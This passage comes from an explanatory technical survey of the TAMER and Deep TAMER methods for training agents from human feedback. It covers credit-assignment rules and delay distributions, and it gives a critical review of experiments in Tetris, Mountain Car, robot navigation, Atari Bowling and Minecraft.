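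(The 2012 paper says that earlier TAMER algorithms created a separate training example for every step in the window. The 2009 pseudocode doesn't do this, since it merges the steps into one example. The description is closer to the rule that Deep TAMER later used.)

Deep TAMER compares every credited action with the full signal. Warnell and colleagues compute the credit with the same integral but use it to weight the squared error:

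loss = cᵢ × (Ĥᵢ − h)²

The loss is smallest when Ĥᵢ = h, whatever the credit, so the predictions for all three credited steps tend toward 1. The credit determines only how strongly the signal influences a prediction, which matters when signals with different values apply to the same prediction. Steps with no credit are not affected.

| Step | Credit | 2009 rule | Aggregate rule | Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
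| 0–0.15 s ago | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s ago | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.30–0.45 s ago | 0.375 | 1.09 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.45–0.60 s ago | 0.375 | 1.09 | 0.375 | 1 |

The three rules differ more in this table than they would early in training. When every prediction is zero, one update has essentially the same effect under all three. With a step size of 0.1, the credited predictions become 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. (For Deep TAMER, this assumes the loss is half the squared error, as is usual.) The rules diverge only as the predictions grow, which can take many signals when the step size is small.

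Under the aggregate rule, the model learns how much feedback an action receives on average, while Deep TAMER's model learns what the feedback is like when the trainer does comment on the action. For example, an aggregate label of 0.375 averages a 37.5 percent chance that the trainer's +1 was for this action with a 62.5 percent chance that the action got nothing. In Deep TAMER, an action that the trainer praises one time in ten can score as high as one that the trainer praises every time.

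Warnell and colleagues expected that judging each action individually would better reflect what trainers mean. Their experiments don't test this change alone, because the TAMER agent they compared against also used a linear model instead of a neural network and learned from each signal only once.

The rules also differ in how soon feedback takes effect. The 2009 rule and Deep TAMER update the model as soon as the program reads a signal. The aggregate rule waits until a step can no longer receive credit, which takes at most 0.6 seconds under the Mountain Car distribution. With Deep TAMER's range, the wait would be up to four seconds, and the agent could repeat a mistake many times before the trainer's objection had any effect.

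### What repeated presses mean

With only two keys, the obvious way for a trainer to express strong approval is to press several times. In the grid-world experiments, Knox and Stone told trainers that the rate of their feedback determined its strength. The aggregate rule fits this instruction well. Suppose the trainer in the Mountain Car example presses "p" again 150 milliseconds after the first press. The second press gives the same credits as the first (0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, from newest to oldest), but each goes to the next newer step. Together, the two presses give four steps labels of 0.25, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.375, in the same order. These labels sum to 2, the number of presses, and a third press would raise the sum to 3.

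Under the 2009 rule, the result depends on whether both presses fall within the same step. If they do, they count as h = 2 and double the values that the predictions tend toward. But few people can press a key twice in 150 milliseconds, so in Mountain Car the presses will usually fall in different steps, and each becomes a separate example with a label of 1. The same four predictions then tend toward 0.43, 1.08, 1.30 and 0.65. The highest value rises from 1.09 to 1.30, while under the aggregate rule it doubles from 0.375 to 0.75.

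In Deep TAMER, a second press leaves the target unchanged. If both signals are +1, the best prediction for every credited action is still 1. Repetition makes the model learn faster and gives the trainer's approval more weight against any disapproval of the same action. For example, if an action gets a +1 with a credit of 0.375 and a −1 with a credit of 0.25, the best prediction is the weighted average, (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.625 = 0.2. Pressing "p" a second time with the same credit would raise it to 0.5. More presses can't raise the best prediction above 1, so the trainer would need an interface that sends larger numbers to express stronger approval.

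Early in training, extra presses have a similar effect under all three rules, because each one moves the predictions further from zero. If the step size is small, the predictions may never get close enough to their final values for the differences between the rules to show. For the same reason, an agent can seem to respond to the strength of feedback when it is really responding to the number of updates.

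### Learning from silence

The 2009 rule and Deep TAMER ignore silence. The aggregate rule gives every step a label, even if it is zero, so the designer can choose whether the model learns from silent steps. Knox and Stone let it do so in the grid world, but not when they reanalyzed their old Mountain Car data.

If the model learns from every step, an action that gets one press half the time ends up with half the predicted feedback of an action that gets one press every time. This is useful if trainers comment more often on the actions they care about most, but misleading if they comment less because they are tired or satisfied. A model that updates only when the trainer gives feedback isn't affected by how often the trainer stays silent, but it can't tell an action the trainer praised once in twenty attempts from one they praised every time.

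The predicted feedback for a praised action also shrinks each time the agent repeats it and the trainer stays silent, by roughly a fifth at the grid world's step size of 0.2. But the prediction never falls below zero, so silence alone won't make a myopic agent switch to an action it has never tried.

A simple remedy is to let the trainer turn learning off. The robot's trainer could do this with a button on a handheld remote, and the robot then kept acting on its learned model without updating it.

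Another option is to treat feedback as discrete communication instead of a numeric reward, as Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) do in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. The algorithm can then interpret a press, or the absence of one, without adding up numbers.

### Does each signal have one recent target?

The credit formula assumes that every signal is about exactly one recent action. Knox and Stone wrote that this would "undoubtedly be wrong at times" but expected the effects to be small, since the formula spreads credit over several actions anyway. The size of the effects depends on how the assumption fails.

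The easiest case is when a trainer judges a short sequence of actions as a whole. In Mountain Car, a trainer might approve of a well-timed change of direction rather than any single 150-millisecond push. Spreading the credit over neighboring steps then roughly matches what the trainer meant, although the agent may credit only part of the sequence. If the trainer means the +1 for all three credited actions, Deep TAMER's targets of 1, 1 and 1 are correct.

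Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study observed trainers giving feedback to steer the agent's next move, which is harder to handle. A delay distribution that starts at 0.2 seconds gives no credit to future actions, so the agent credits encouragement for its next move to earlier actions. If a trainer presses "p" to urge a hesitating car to the right, the agent learns to hesitate. Spreading the credit over more past actions doesn't help.

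The formula also doesn't account for what happened in each step. It uses the probability of a delay, given that the trainer is responding to a certain action, as the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. The two are equal only if every moment was equally likely to prompt feedback. In Bowling, the trainer is much more likely to respond to the release of the ball than to any frame in which the player just watches it roll, yet under a uniform distribution both kinds of step get the same credit. A better estimate would also account for how noteworthy each action was, which would require a model of what trainers pay attention to.

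With physical robots, the trainer may also see an action start later than the program records it. The wheeled robot took a moment to visibly change its movement after the program chose a new action. Suppose the program switches from turning to driving forward, but the robot keeps turning for another half second. If the trainer presses the negative button because of the turn, the press may arrive 0.9 seconds after the switch. With an assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the program then assigns all of the negative feedback to driving forward. Knox and colleagues made actions last longer, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the rest, so that the trainer had time to see each action and respond to it. They also had the robot repeat its previous action when several actions had the same predicted feedback, since fewer changes of action leave fewer moments when the timing is ambiguous.

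### When the assumed delay is wrong

A narrow delay distribution matches feedback to actions precisely if it is right, but can badly mislead the agent if it is wrong. For example, suppose an agent alternates between a good action and a bad one, spending 0.6 seconds on each. The trainer presses "p" for every good action and "n" for every bad one, always 0.4 seconds after the middle of the action. With an assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, every signal goes entirely to the right action. If a slower trainer responds a full second after the middle of the action, all the praise goes to the bad action and all the blame to the good one. The agent then learns the opposite of what the trainer wants, and more feedback makes the problem worse.

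A wide distribution makes the opposite error less severe, but it also weakens correct feedback. With an assumed delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds, about 53 percent of the first trainer's "p" goes to good spells and 47 percent to bad ones, and the "n" is split the other way. Adding the two leaves the good action with about 5 percent of the credit it would have had under the narrow distribution. The good action still ranks higher, but a few careless presses could reverse the order. For the slower trainer, the difference is just as small but favors the bad action.

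The wide distribution works better when the important actions are rare and far apart. Warnell and colleagues compared a wide uniform distribution with gamma(2.0, 0.28) in Bowling, and agents learned better with the uniform one. (They give the uniform distribution's lower limit as 0.2 seconds in their method description and 0.28 seconds in this comparison.) They think this is probably because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw or the spin that mattered. The gamma distribution puts only about 0.6 percent of its probability on delays of that length, while the uniform distribution puts more than half there.

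These trainers needed time both to react and to see the result, whereas TAMER assumes that trainers judge an action by its expected consequences soon after seeing it. A longer delay distribution can account for the wait if the result follows within a few seconds, but not if the result depends on many actions over a minute, because each action would then get only a tiny share of the credit.

The comparison covered only one game and was small, with nine trainers using the uniform distribution and eight using the gamma distribution. The two distributions also differed in shape and width. The comparison shows that the choice of distribution can matter a great deal, but a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds would be a poor default for Mountain Car, where the right action can change within a second.

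## Experiments with human trainers in Tetris, Mountain Car and robot navigation

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER with volunteer trainers in Tetris and Mountain Car. They scored the agents by rows cleared in Tetris and by time to reach the goal in Mountain Car. The trainers knew about these scores and tried to get the best ones they could. This allowed a comparison with autonomous learners, which learn from environment reward without a human teacher.

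### Nine Tetris trainers

Five of the nine Tetris trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and the other four had no background in computer science. Each trainer practiced twice, once to get used to the keys and once after receiving the two tips on strategy. The second practice could last as long as the trainer liked, with a fresh agent on request. The trainer then taught a new agent for ten games, and only this third run counted. Knox and Stone promised good vodka or a restaurant meal to the person whose agent cleared the most rows in those games.

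By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 rows on average. Knox and Stone found that the amount of feedback trainers gave rose until the third game, as the games got longer, and then dropped sharply although the games stayed about as long. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

From the sixth game on, most agents therefore played with a fixed policy, and their scores varied, sometimes widely, only because the pieces came in a different order. In game 9, one agent cleared 809 rows, more than all nine agents together had cleared in game 3 (about 593). This one game added almost 90 rows to the average for game 9, so the higher average doesn't mean the agents were still learning.

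### The comparison with published scores

Knox and Stone compared these results with scores that other researchers had published:

| Method | Rows per game at game 3 | Rows per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
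| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The first two autonomous methods learn a value function. The last two search directly for good weights by playing many games with different sets and building on those that score best. TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the best autonomous methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many rows.

The early gap is less informative than the zeros in the table suggest. The genetic algorithm played 500 games before its policy first changed, and the cross-entropy method played 100, so neither had started to learn by game 3. Policy iteration also collected several games before each update, but it started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 rows per game. Knox and Stone give that figure in their text but list "about 0" in their table. They also write that policy iteration reached several thousand rows after about 50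 games, while the table gives 1,500 games for its peak.

The table omits TAMER's closest rival at game 3, another version of the relational method that cleared about 42 rows in its third game. Knox and Stone report this result and explain that Jan Ramon and Kurt Driessens, who developed the method, rejected that version because it had lost its skill by the fifth game and later played worse than a random player. Knox and Stone also tried Sarsa(λ), which updates its weights a little at a time, as TAMER does, but they could only get it to about 30 rows per game after hundreds of games.

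Tetris scores are hard to compare. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Building Controllers for Tetris*, explain that the scores of a fixed Tetris player have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so an average over N games is accurate, with 95 percent confidence, only to within about 2/√N of its value. For nine games, that is two-thirds, so an observed average of 65.89 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 22 to 110. Differences between the nine trainers make the range wider still. TAMER still has a lead over the 5 rows of the relational method, but these results don't establish a lead over the rejected 42-row version.

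Small differences in the rules affect scores too. Thiery and Scherrer tested one strong player under several versions of the game. It cleared about 5.2 million rows per game when it ruled out moves that would end the game immediately, but only about 850,000 when it could consider them. Removing one row from the board cut the 5.2 million to 2.5 million. The genetic algorithm in the table also received the next piece as input, while the TAMER agent received only the current one.

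The comparison is still useful when only a few games can be played. A method that needs 100 games before its first improvement doesn't help someone who can run only five, whatever the reason for the delay. The evidence supports this kind of claim better than it supports an exact ratio of learning speeds. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, later made the looser claim that TAMER agents averaged 50 rows per game within five games, while methods without a human needed tens or hundreds of games to reach that average.

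### What the agents and trainers started with

The TAMER agent used Tetris features from earlier research, so it did not have to learn what matters on the board. The cross-entropy method had used the same features to reach about 350,000 rows. The agent only had to find about twenty weights, which is one reason it could learn from so few examples. The features can't be the whole explanation, since policy iteration and the cross-entropy method had them too and took much longer. But the experiment gives little evidence about how TAMER would perform on tasks for which nobody has yet found good features.

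The trainers also had a head start. Before the counted run with a new agent, each had trained at least one other agent and seen which feedback worked. "Game 3" counts only the new agent's games. This is a fair measure of how fast an agent learns from a practiced trainer, but it leaves out the practice runs a first-time user would need. Those runs matter especially with a physical robot, because they could damage it.

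Nine people are also too few to show how often training fails. In a later, larger experiment, reported in *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had 79 undergraduates train Tetris agents with 46 features after a short practice. They saved each agent's model at regular intervals and tested the saved models without further feedback. After 720 placements, 47 of the agents cleared more than 100 rows per game, so most trainers did better than the 2009 average. But 23 agents, more than a quarter, cleared no more than one row per game, and only two cleared between 5 and 20.

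In two of the three experimental groups, the agents were designed to sometimes choose worse actions, which may have made them harder to train, so those numbers aren't a reliable estimate of how often ordinary TAMER fails. They do show that an average can be unrepresentative of nearly all the agents it is based on.

### Why the Tetris agents peaked early

The same kind of linear model with the same features can play Tetris far better than the TAMER agents did, so Knox and Stone looked for the cause in how the agent learned. They suspected the small, constant-size updates after each piece of feedback, since Sarsa and Q-learning update their weights similarly and had also done badly in Tetris. They also thought the features might be good enough to pick strong placements but not to predict a trainer's feedback accurately. They based both ideas on an informal analysis and did not test them separately.

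The trainers' decision to stop also affects the results. If a trainer can't see what is wrong with the agent's play, or can't get it to change, the trainer stops giving feedback and the agent stops learning. It is hard to tell from the scores whether the trainers had no more knowledge to offer or the agent could no longer use it.

A self-described average player built a much stronger Tetris program without TAMER. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, describe how Pierre Dellacherie chose six features and adjusted their weights by trial and error. His program cleared about 660,000 rows per game. His features differed from those used with TAMER, and he could change the weights directly instead of pressing "p" and "n". Changing the weights takes technical skill, which TAMER was supposed to make unnecessary.

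Several methods that learned a value function got worse after reaching their peak score, often losing more than half of it, but TAMER seemed to avoid this. Knox and Stone write that it clearly did not get worse, but they base this on a session in which one of them trained the agent. The volunteers had mostly stopped giving feedback by that point, and an agent can't unlearn anything once its model stops changing.

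The peak scores of other methods soon rose much further. Thiery and Scherrer reached about 35 million rows per game in 2009, and a reinforcement learning method reached 51 million in 2013. But in 2019 Algorta and Şimşek wrote that the best methods still needed hundreds of thousands of samples, and they listed reliable learning from little experience as an open problem.

### Mountain Car

The Mountain Car experiment had a better comparison, because Knox and Stone ran the autonomous learner, Sarsa(λ), themselves on the same task. They gave it the same type of linear model and the same features as TAMER. They tuned one version for the best total score over the first 3 episodes (attempts to reach the goal) and another for the best total over the first 20. For each version, they changed one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated this at least fifty times.

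Nineteen people trained the TAMER agents, fifteen with a computer science background and four without. According to the instructions, trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up the hill. Knox and Stone worried that trainers would settle for a car that merely reached the goal, so they told them this wasn't good enough. Each trainer then trained three agents for twenty episodes per agent. The first run was practice, and the results combine the second and third.

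Throughout the twenty episodes, the TAMER agents did better on average than the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes. They also beat the one tuned for 20 episodes during the first five, after which TAMER and that agent did about equally well. TAMER's total time over all twenty episodes was therefore lower than either Sarsa agent's. The advantage was much smaller than in Tetris.

Agents trained by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone chose the best and worst trainers by their results over all three runs, including the two they then plotted. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore be luck, and it would probably shrink in a new experiment with the same people.

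The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. These four didn't need technical knowledge, but the group is too small to show that it makes no difference in general.

The learning curves don't include either side's preparation. Tuning Sarsa took far more than twenty episodes, and without it Sarsa might have learned more slowly. The trainers had already driven the car and trained a practice agent. The comparison covers only twenty episodes, so it can't settle whether Sarsa or the human-trained agents would do better after hundreds. Knox and Stone expected well-tuned autonomous agents to do better in the long run, and they suggested using human feedback early and environment reward for fine-tuning later. They later reused the feedback models of these nineteen trainers to study how far ahead an agent should look.

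### Five behaviors for a physical robot

In 2013, Knox and colleagues used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot from the MIT Media Lab whose movements lagged behind its program's choices. Nexi is a Mobile-Dexterous-Social (MDS) robot, a type built for research on movement, handling objects and interaction with people. They tested whether a person could teach the same robot several different behaviors by changing only the feedback and the way they interacted with it.

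The trainer moved an object around the room, and Nexi reacted to it. The learning program received the object's distance and direction and chose whether to turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. Nexi moved slowly, covering about 11 centimeters per forward step and turning about 21 degrees per turning step at its intended speeds.

To predict the feedback for an action, the program averaged the feedback from the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action. With 25 stored examples of an action, it used the five most similar. It also moved the predictions toward zero, more strongly when the examples were less similar, so that a few early punishments would not make Nexi avoid an action everywhere.

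Knox taught the robot five behaviors:

| Behavior | What Nexi should do | Minutes of active training | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
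| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

All five behaviors eventually worked. The total times include periods when Knox had switched learning off. He trained "go to" first, so the times don't show that it was the hardest behavior. For the other four, he had half a day more experience, a better training strategy and an improved setup.

### When the trainer and the robot see different things

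Several training sessions with the robot Nexi failed, nearly always because the trainer misunderstood what it was doing or what it perceived. The trainer could see the room but not Nexi's estimate of where the object was. Such misunderstandings are rarely a problem in a simulation like Tetris, where the screen shows the trainer the same board that the program receives.

That estimate came from infrared cameras. When the object left their range, the program kept using its last known position. For example, a trainer teaching the robot to approach the object might carry it out of range to the robot's left. The program would still place the object straight ahead, so the robot would drive forward. The trainer would disapprove, and the program would learn that driving toward an object straight ahead is bad.

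This was the most common reason for failed sessions. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and after that the remaining four behaviors succeeded in consecutive sessions. The other main problem was the lag in Nexi's movements.

An alarm alerts the trainer that the robot's information is out of date. A designer could go further and show the trainer only what the robot senses. Knox and colleagues point to an experiment by Christopher Crick and others in which people demonstrated a task by remote control. People who saw only the robot's limited view did the task worse than those who saw a video feed, but the robot learned more from the limited-view demonstrations. Extra information on a display can also change how much feedback people give. Li, Hung and colleagues studied this effect in simulation in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement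 in the TAMER Framework*.

The Nexi study shows that an expert could teach a real robot several behaviors with TAMER in minutes. It doesn't show that other people could, because the only trainer was Knox, who had helped invent the method and was adjusting the system on the same day. The study also didn't score the behaviors numerically. Knox and colleagues called for work with many trainers and other tasks.

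### A second robot, and a less favorable result

Another team got mixed results with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced COACH, compares the two methods on five behaviors involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and one of the paper's co-authors did all the training. COACH learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three: following the ball, backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far, and keeping the ball at a middle distance.

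TAMER failed at the two behaviors that the trainer built up from simpler ones. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave a single strong reward for the whole trip. TAMER could credit only actions from the 0.8 seconds before the reward, so most of the trip received no credit. The other behavior was to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After learning about the cylinder, the TAMER agent forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

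The COACH team traced the forgetting to the way TAMER treats feedback as a number to predict. To reproduce it, they used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer gave it one reward for this, it drove forward.

Praise can have this effect when its label is lower than the model's prediction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model predicts 3 for staying and 2 for driving forward. A single reward gives staying a label of 1. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.6 × (1 − 3) = 1.8, and driving forward now ranks first. COACH doesn't have this problem because any positive signal makes the action it follows more likely.

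The comparison favored COACH in some ways. The trainer reduced the feedback as the robot improved, a strategy that COACH supports and TAMER does not. A trainer who kept the strength of the feedback constant might have avoided some of the forgetting. The study had only one trainer and no numerical scores, so it doesn't show how often TAMER would fail with other people.

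## Deep TAMER: learning from images

In Tetris and Mountain Car, a programmer chose in advance what the agent would measure, and the robot Nexi received the distance and direction of a single object. Warnell, Peter Stone and colleagues built Deep TAMER for tasks where the agent receives only images, and they tested it on Atari Bowling.

### Why a linear model fails on pixels

The Bowling agent's state consists of the two most recent screens in grayscale, which together show the ball's direction. Each screen is 160 by 160 pixels, so the state contains 51,200 numbers. A linear model with separate weights for each of the game's four actions has 204,800 weights, compared with about twenty in Tetris. A fifteen-minute session produces only about a thousand feedback signals.

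More feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because a linear model gives each pixel a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the ball can be high or low on the lane, and so can the remaining pins. The trainer gives +1 for letting the ball roll straight on when the two positions match and −1 when they don't. A linear model adds one number for the ball's position to another for the pins' position. Whatever the weights are,

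Ĥ(high, high) + Ĥ(low, low) = Ĥ(high, low) + Ĥ(low, high)

The trainer's feedback adds up to +2 on the left and −2 on the right, so no weights can fit it. The closest fit predicts 0 in all four cases, which doesn't help the agent choose an action. A programmer could fix this by adding a feature for the distance between ball and pins, but then the agent would again depend on hand-made features.

A *deep neural network* can learn such combinations itself. It passes the image through several layers, each computing new features from the previous layer's output. A *convolutional* network, the usual type for images, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognize a pattern wherever it appears.

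Such a network is hard to train from key presses because it has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. Deep reinforcement learning programs of the time needed tens of millions of frames to learn Atari games. A key press gives a single number about something that happened in the last few seconds, and neighboring frames look almost the same. Many different parameter settings could reproduce a thousand presses, and most would probably predict badly on new screens.

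### Training most of the network before the trainer arrives

Warnell and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting the feedback model in two. The first part, the *encoder* f, turns the 51,200 pixel values into 100 numbers. The second part, z, predicts feedback from those 100 numbers:

Ĥ(s, a) = z(f(s), a)

The encoder has 76,035 parameters, but it can learn them without any feedback. Warnell and colleagues had a program play at random in a simulator and collected the screens. They then trained the encoder together with a *decoder* g, a mirror image of the encoder that tries to rebuild the original screens from the 100 numbers. This pair of networks is an *autoencoder*, and its training minimizes the average of

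‖s − g(f(s))‖²

which is the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the decoder can rebuild a screen from 100 numbers, those numbers must contain most of what is on it. After this training, Warnell and colleagues discarded the decoder and froze the encoder, so that the trainer's feedback could no longer change it.

Because the encoder is frozen, human feedback cannot restore details it has failed to capture. The squared difference weights all pixels equally, so an autoencoder can leave out a small ball with little increase in error, even though the ball matters most to the player. The encoder also learns only from screens that a random player reaches. In Bowling, these include the screens that matter later, since even random play sends balls down the lane. In a game with many levels, a random player might never leave the first one, and the encoder would then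 have to describe screens unlike any it had learned from.

The part that learns from the trainer has two layers of 16 units and one output for each action. Assuming the usual constant term for each unit, this comes to 1,956 parameters, about 1 percent of what the linear model needs on raw pixels. When feedback arrives for an action, the program corrects only that action's output, but all four actions share the two layers, so the correction can also shift the predictions for the other actions.

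### Using each signal many times

The second change was a *feedback replay buffer*, which stores each feedback signal along with the states and actions it may have been about. Deep TAMER learns from these stored signals throughout the session instead of using each one only once.

At each time step, the program does the following:

1. Observe the state and take the action with the highest predicted feedback.
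2. Record the state, the action, and the times at which the step began and ended.
3. If new feedback has arrived, pair it with every step inside the delay window and add these pairs to the buffer.
4. Update the model once on the new pairs.
5. On every tenth step, whether or not feedback has arrived, pick several old signals at random from the buffer and update the model once on their pairs.

Both updates use the squared error weighted by credit. Step 4 lets the trainer's latest feedback affect the agent immediately, and step 5 provides most of the updates. At 20 steps per second, a fifteen-minute session has 18,000 steps. With one signal every 25 steps, the model gets about 720 updates from new feedback and 1,800 from the buffer.

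Deep reinforcement learning programs often use replay buffers too, mainly to keep learning stable. Warnell and colleagues used theirs because feedback is scarce.

The buffer also keeps the agent learning while the trainer is silent. Silence still doesn't count as a label, but the updates in step 5 keep moving the predictions toward the stored feedback. A satisfied trainer who leaves can no longer assume that the agent will stay as it is, unless someone turns learning off.

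### The Bowling experiment

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. A game has ten frames and a maximum score of 270. Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games to give Warnell and colleagues a score for comparison, then practiced giving feedback for ten minutes and trained a fresh agent for fifteen minutes. Nine trainers also followed the same procedure with a linear TAMER agent that used the same screens.

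The linear agents didn't learn to play usefully. The Deep TAMER agents overtook the trainers' average score after about seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. After fifteen minutes, all nine had at least matched their own trainer, and six had done better.

Warnell and colleagues published these scores only as curves. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, later put numbers on them for comparison with their own method, which adds human feedback to the environment reward:

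| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| FRESH | 187 |
| Deep TAMER | about 180 |
| Human expert | about 150 |
| Double DQN | 70.5 |

The best published result for Double DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning, is 70.5 after long training. Warnell and colleagues also ran it for the same fifteen minutes as the human-trained agents, along with A3C, which learns from 16 copies of the game at once. Neither learned anything useful in that time. Even after 50 to 100 million steps, such methods still did not play well. At the speed of the training sessions, 50 million steps would take 29 days.

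Deep TAMER worked much better than linear TAMER on images, but the comparison does not show which of its changes caused the improvement. Warnell and colleagues did not report testing a linear model on the encoder's 100 numbers, which would have shown how much the encoder contributed by itself.

The trainers' own scores were a fairly weak standard, since they came from two games that also introduced them to Bowling. The professional's score is a better one. The comparison with deep reinforcement learning is a fair measure of how much playing time each method needs, but it doesn't compare the learning algorithms on equal terms, because the trainers already knew what good bowling looks like.

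### Why Bowling suits the method

Bowling is hard for a program that learns from the score. Xiao and colleagues explain that when all the pins fall in one turn, the game awards the points at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's own points. The learner can easily credit the wrong throw as a result. A trainer sees the pins fall and can respond within seconds.

The player also makes few important decisions in a game: where to stand, when to release the ball, and whether and when to curve it. The result of each throw is visible within the four seconds that Deep TAMER's delay window covers, and the scene then looks much the same as before. Good play requires precise timing, but anyone can see whether a throw was good. Warnell and colleagues suggest that this difference is why Deep TAMER also beat an earlier method that learned from human demonstrations.

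The experiment shows that a person can teach an agent from pixels in fifteen minutes when the results of its actions come quickly and are easy to judge. It provides little evidence about games in which a mistake becomes apparent only a minute later or the scenery keeps changing. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game and did almost no tuning because data from human trainers are hard to collect.

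### Delayed, missing and wrong feedback

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested Deep TAMER with infrequent or delayed feedback. Their trainer was a program that gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. This let them control how often and how late feedback arrived, and average each result over 30 runs.

The experiments used two small grid tasks. In Maze, the agent had to find a goal on an 8 by 8 grid. In Taxi, it had to pick up a passenger on a 5 by 5 grid and drive to a destination. In most runs, the agents received their coordinates, but in one version of Maze they received only the contents of the eight surrounding cells. No agent learned from images, so the experiments test Deep TAMER's learning rule and buffer but not its encoder.

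Arakawa and colleagues compared four learners: Deep TAMER, a deep Q-network (DQN) that used only environment reward, a DQN that added human feedback to that reward, and their own DQN-TAMER. The last of these trains a value function Q and a feedback model Ĥ separately and takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.37, so the trainer's influence is strongest early.

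In the runs with delay, feedback came immediately 30 percent of the time, one step late 60 percent of the time and two steps late 10 percent of the time. The agents assumed the three cases were equally likely. The DQN that simply added feedback to its reward did better than a plain DQN when there was no delay, but not when feedback was delayed. Rarer feedback hurt every learner that used feedback, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the simulated trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER, which did best overall, continued to learn from the environment reward.

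That result is unsurprising, because Deep TAMER receives no environment reward and has nothing new to learn from once feedback ends. The experiment fairly tests whether a second source of information helps, but it is a less fair test of TAMER's central idea because the simulated trainer did not look ahead. If the way to the goal leads around a wall, this trainer punishes the detour, and an agent that predicts the trainer's feedback perfectly will keep turning back. In Taxi, the trainer's rule covers only distance, so it is unclear whether it would give positive feedback for picking up the passenger, as a person would.

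Only one demonstration, with a small robot car in a physical maze, included wrong feedback. A camera watched a person's face, and software counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The software misread about 15 percent of expressions, but the car still learned the maze. Arakawa and colleagues ran this demonstration only with DQN-TAMER, so it doesn't show how such errors affect Deep TAMER.

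### Walking and patrolling in Minecraft

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used human trainers to compare Deep TAMER with Deep COACH, their image-based version of COACH. The agent moved around a room in the video game Minecraft by going forward, turning left or turning right. Both methods used the same frozen encoder, which the researchers had trained beforehand on 10,000 images from random play.

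In the first task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of the room. Over five trials, both methods learned this within a few episodes, although Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behavior began to change.

The second task was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise, and Deep TAMER did worse. It stopped often along the way, and in some of the three trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but usually recovered. Deep TAMER's replay buffer was evidently not enough to prevent the forgetting, though it should reduce it by training repeatedly on old feedback.

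Deep TAMER also got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the delay windows of successive signals. If an agent turns left and then right within the same window, a "good" meant for one turn also raises the prediction for the other, making the two turns hard to distinguish.

This comparison is fairer than the one with DQN-TAMER because it used real people and equal inputs. However, two of Deep COACH's inventors did all the training, and they chose the settings by informal trial and error. The failures show what can go wrong, but three to five trials per task are too few to estimate how often it happens.

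### When there are too many actions to compare

Deep TAMER has one output per action and picks the action with the largest output. This works for four buttons but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. A designer could divide the range into steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly when an action consists of several numbers. With ten steps per number, an action made of three numbers needs 1,000 outputs, and a robot arm with seven joints needs ten million. *Reinforcement learning combined with human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien and Ertel, 2012) addressed this problem five years before Deep TAMER.

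An *actor-critic* method avoids the search by training a second model. The *critic* is the feedback model, which now takes the action as an input and returns a single prediction. The *actor* is a network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. To improve the actor, the program computes how the critic's prediction would change if the action were slightly different, then adjusts the actor to raise that prediction.

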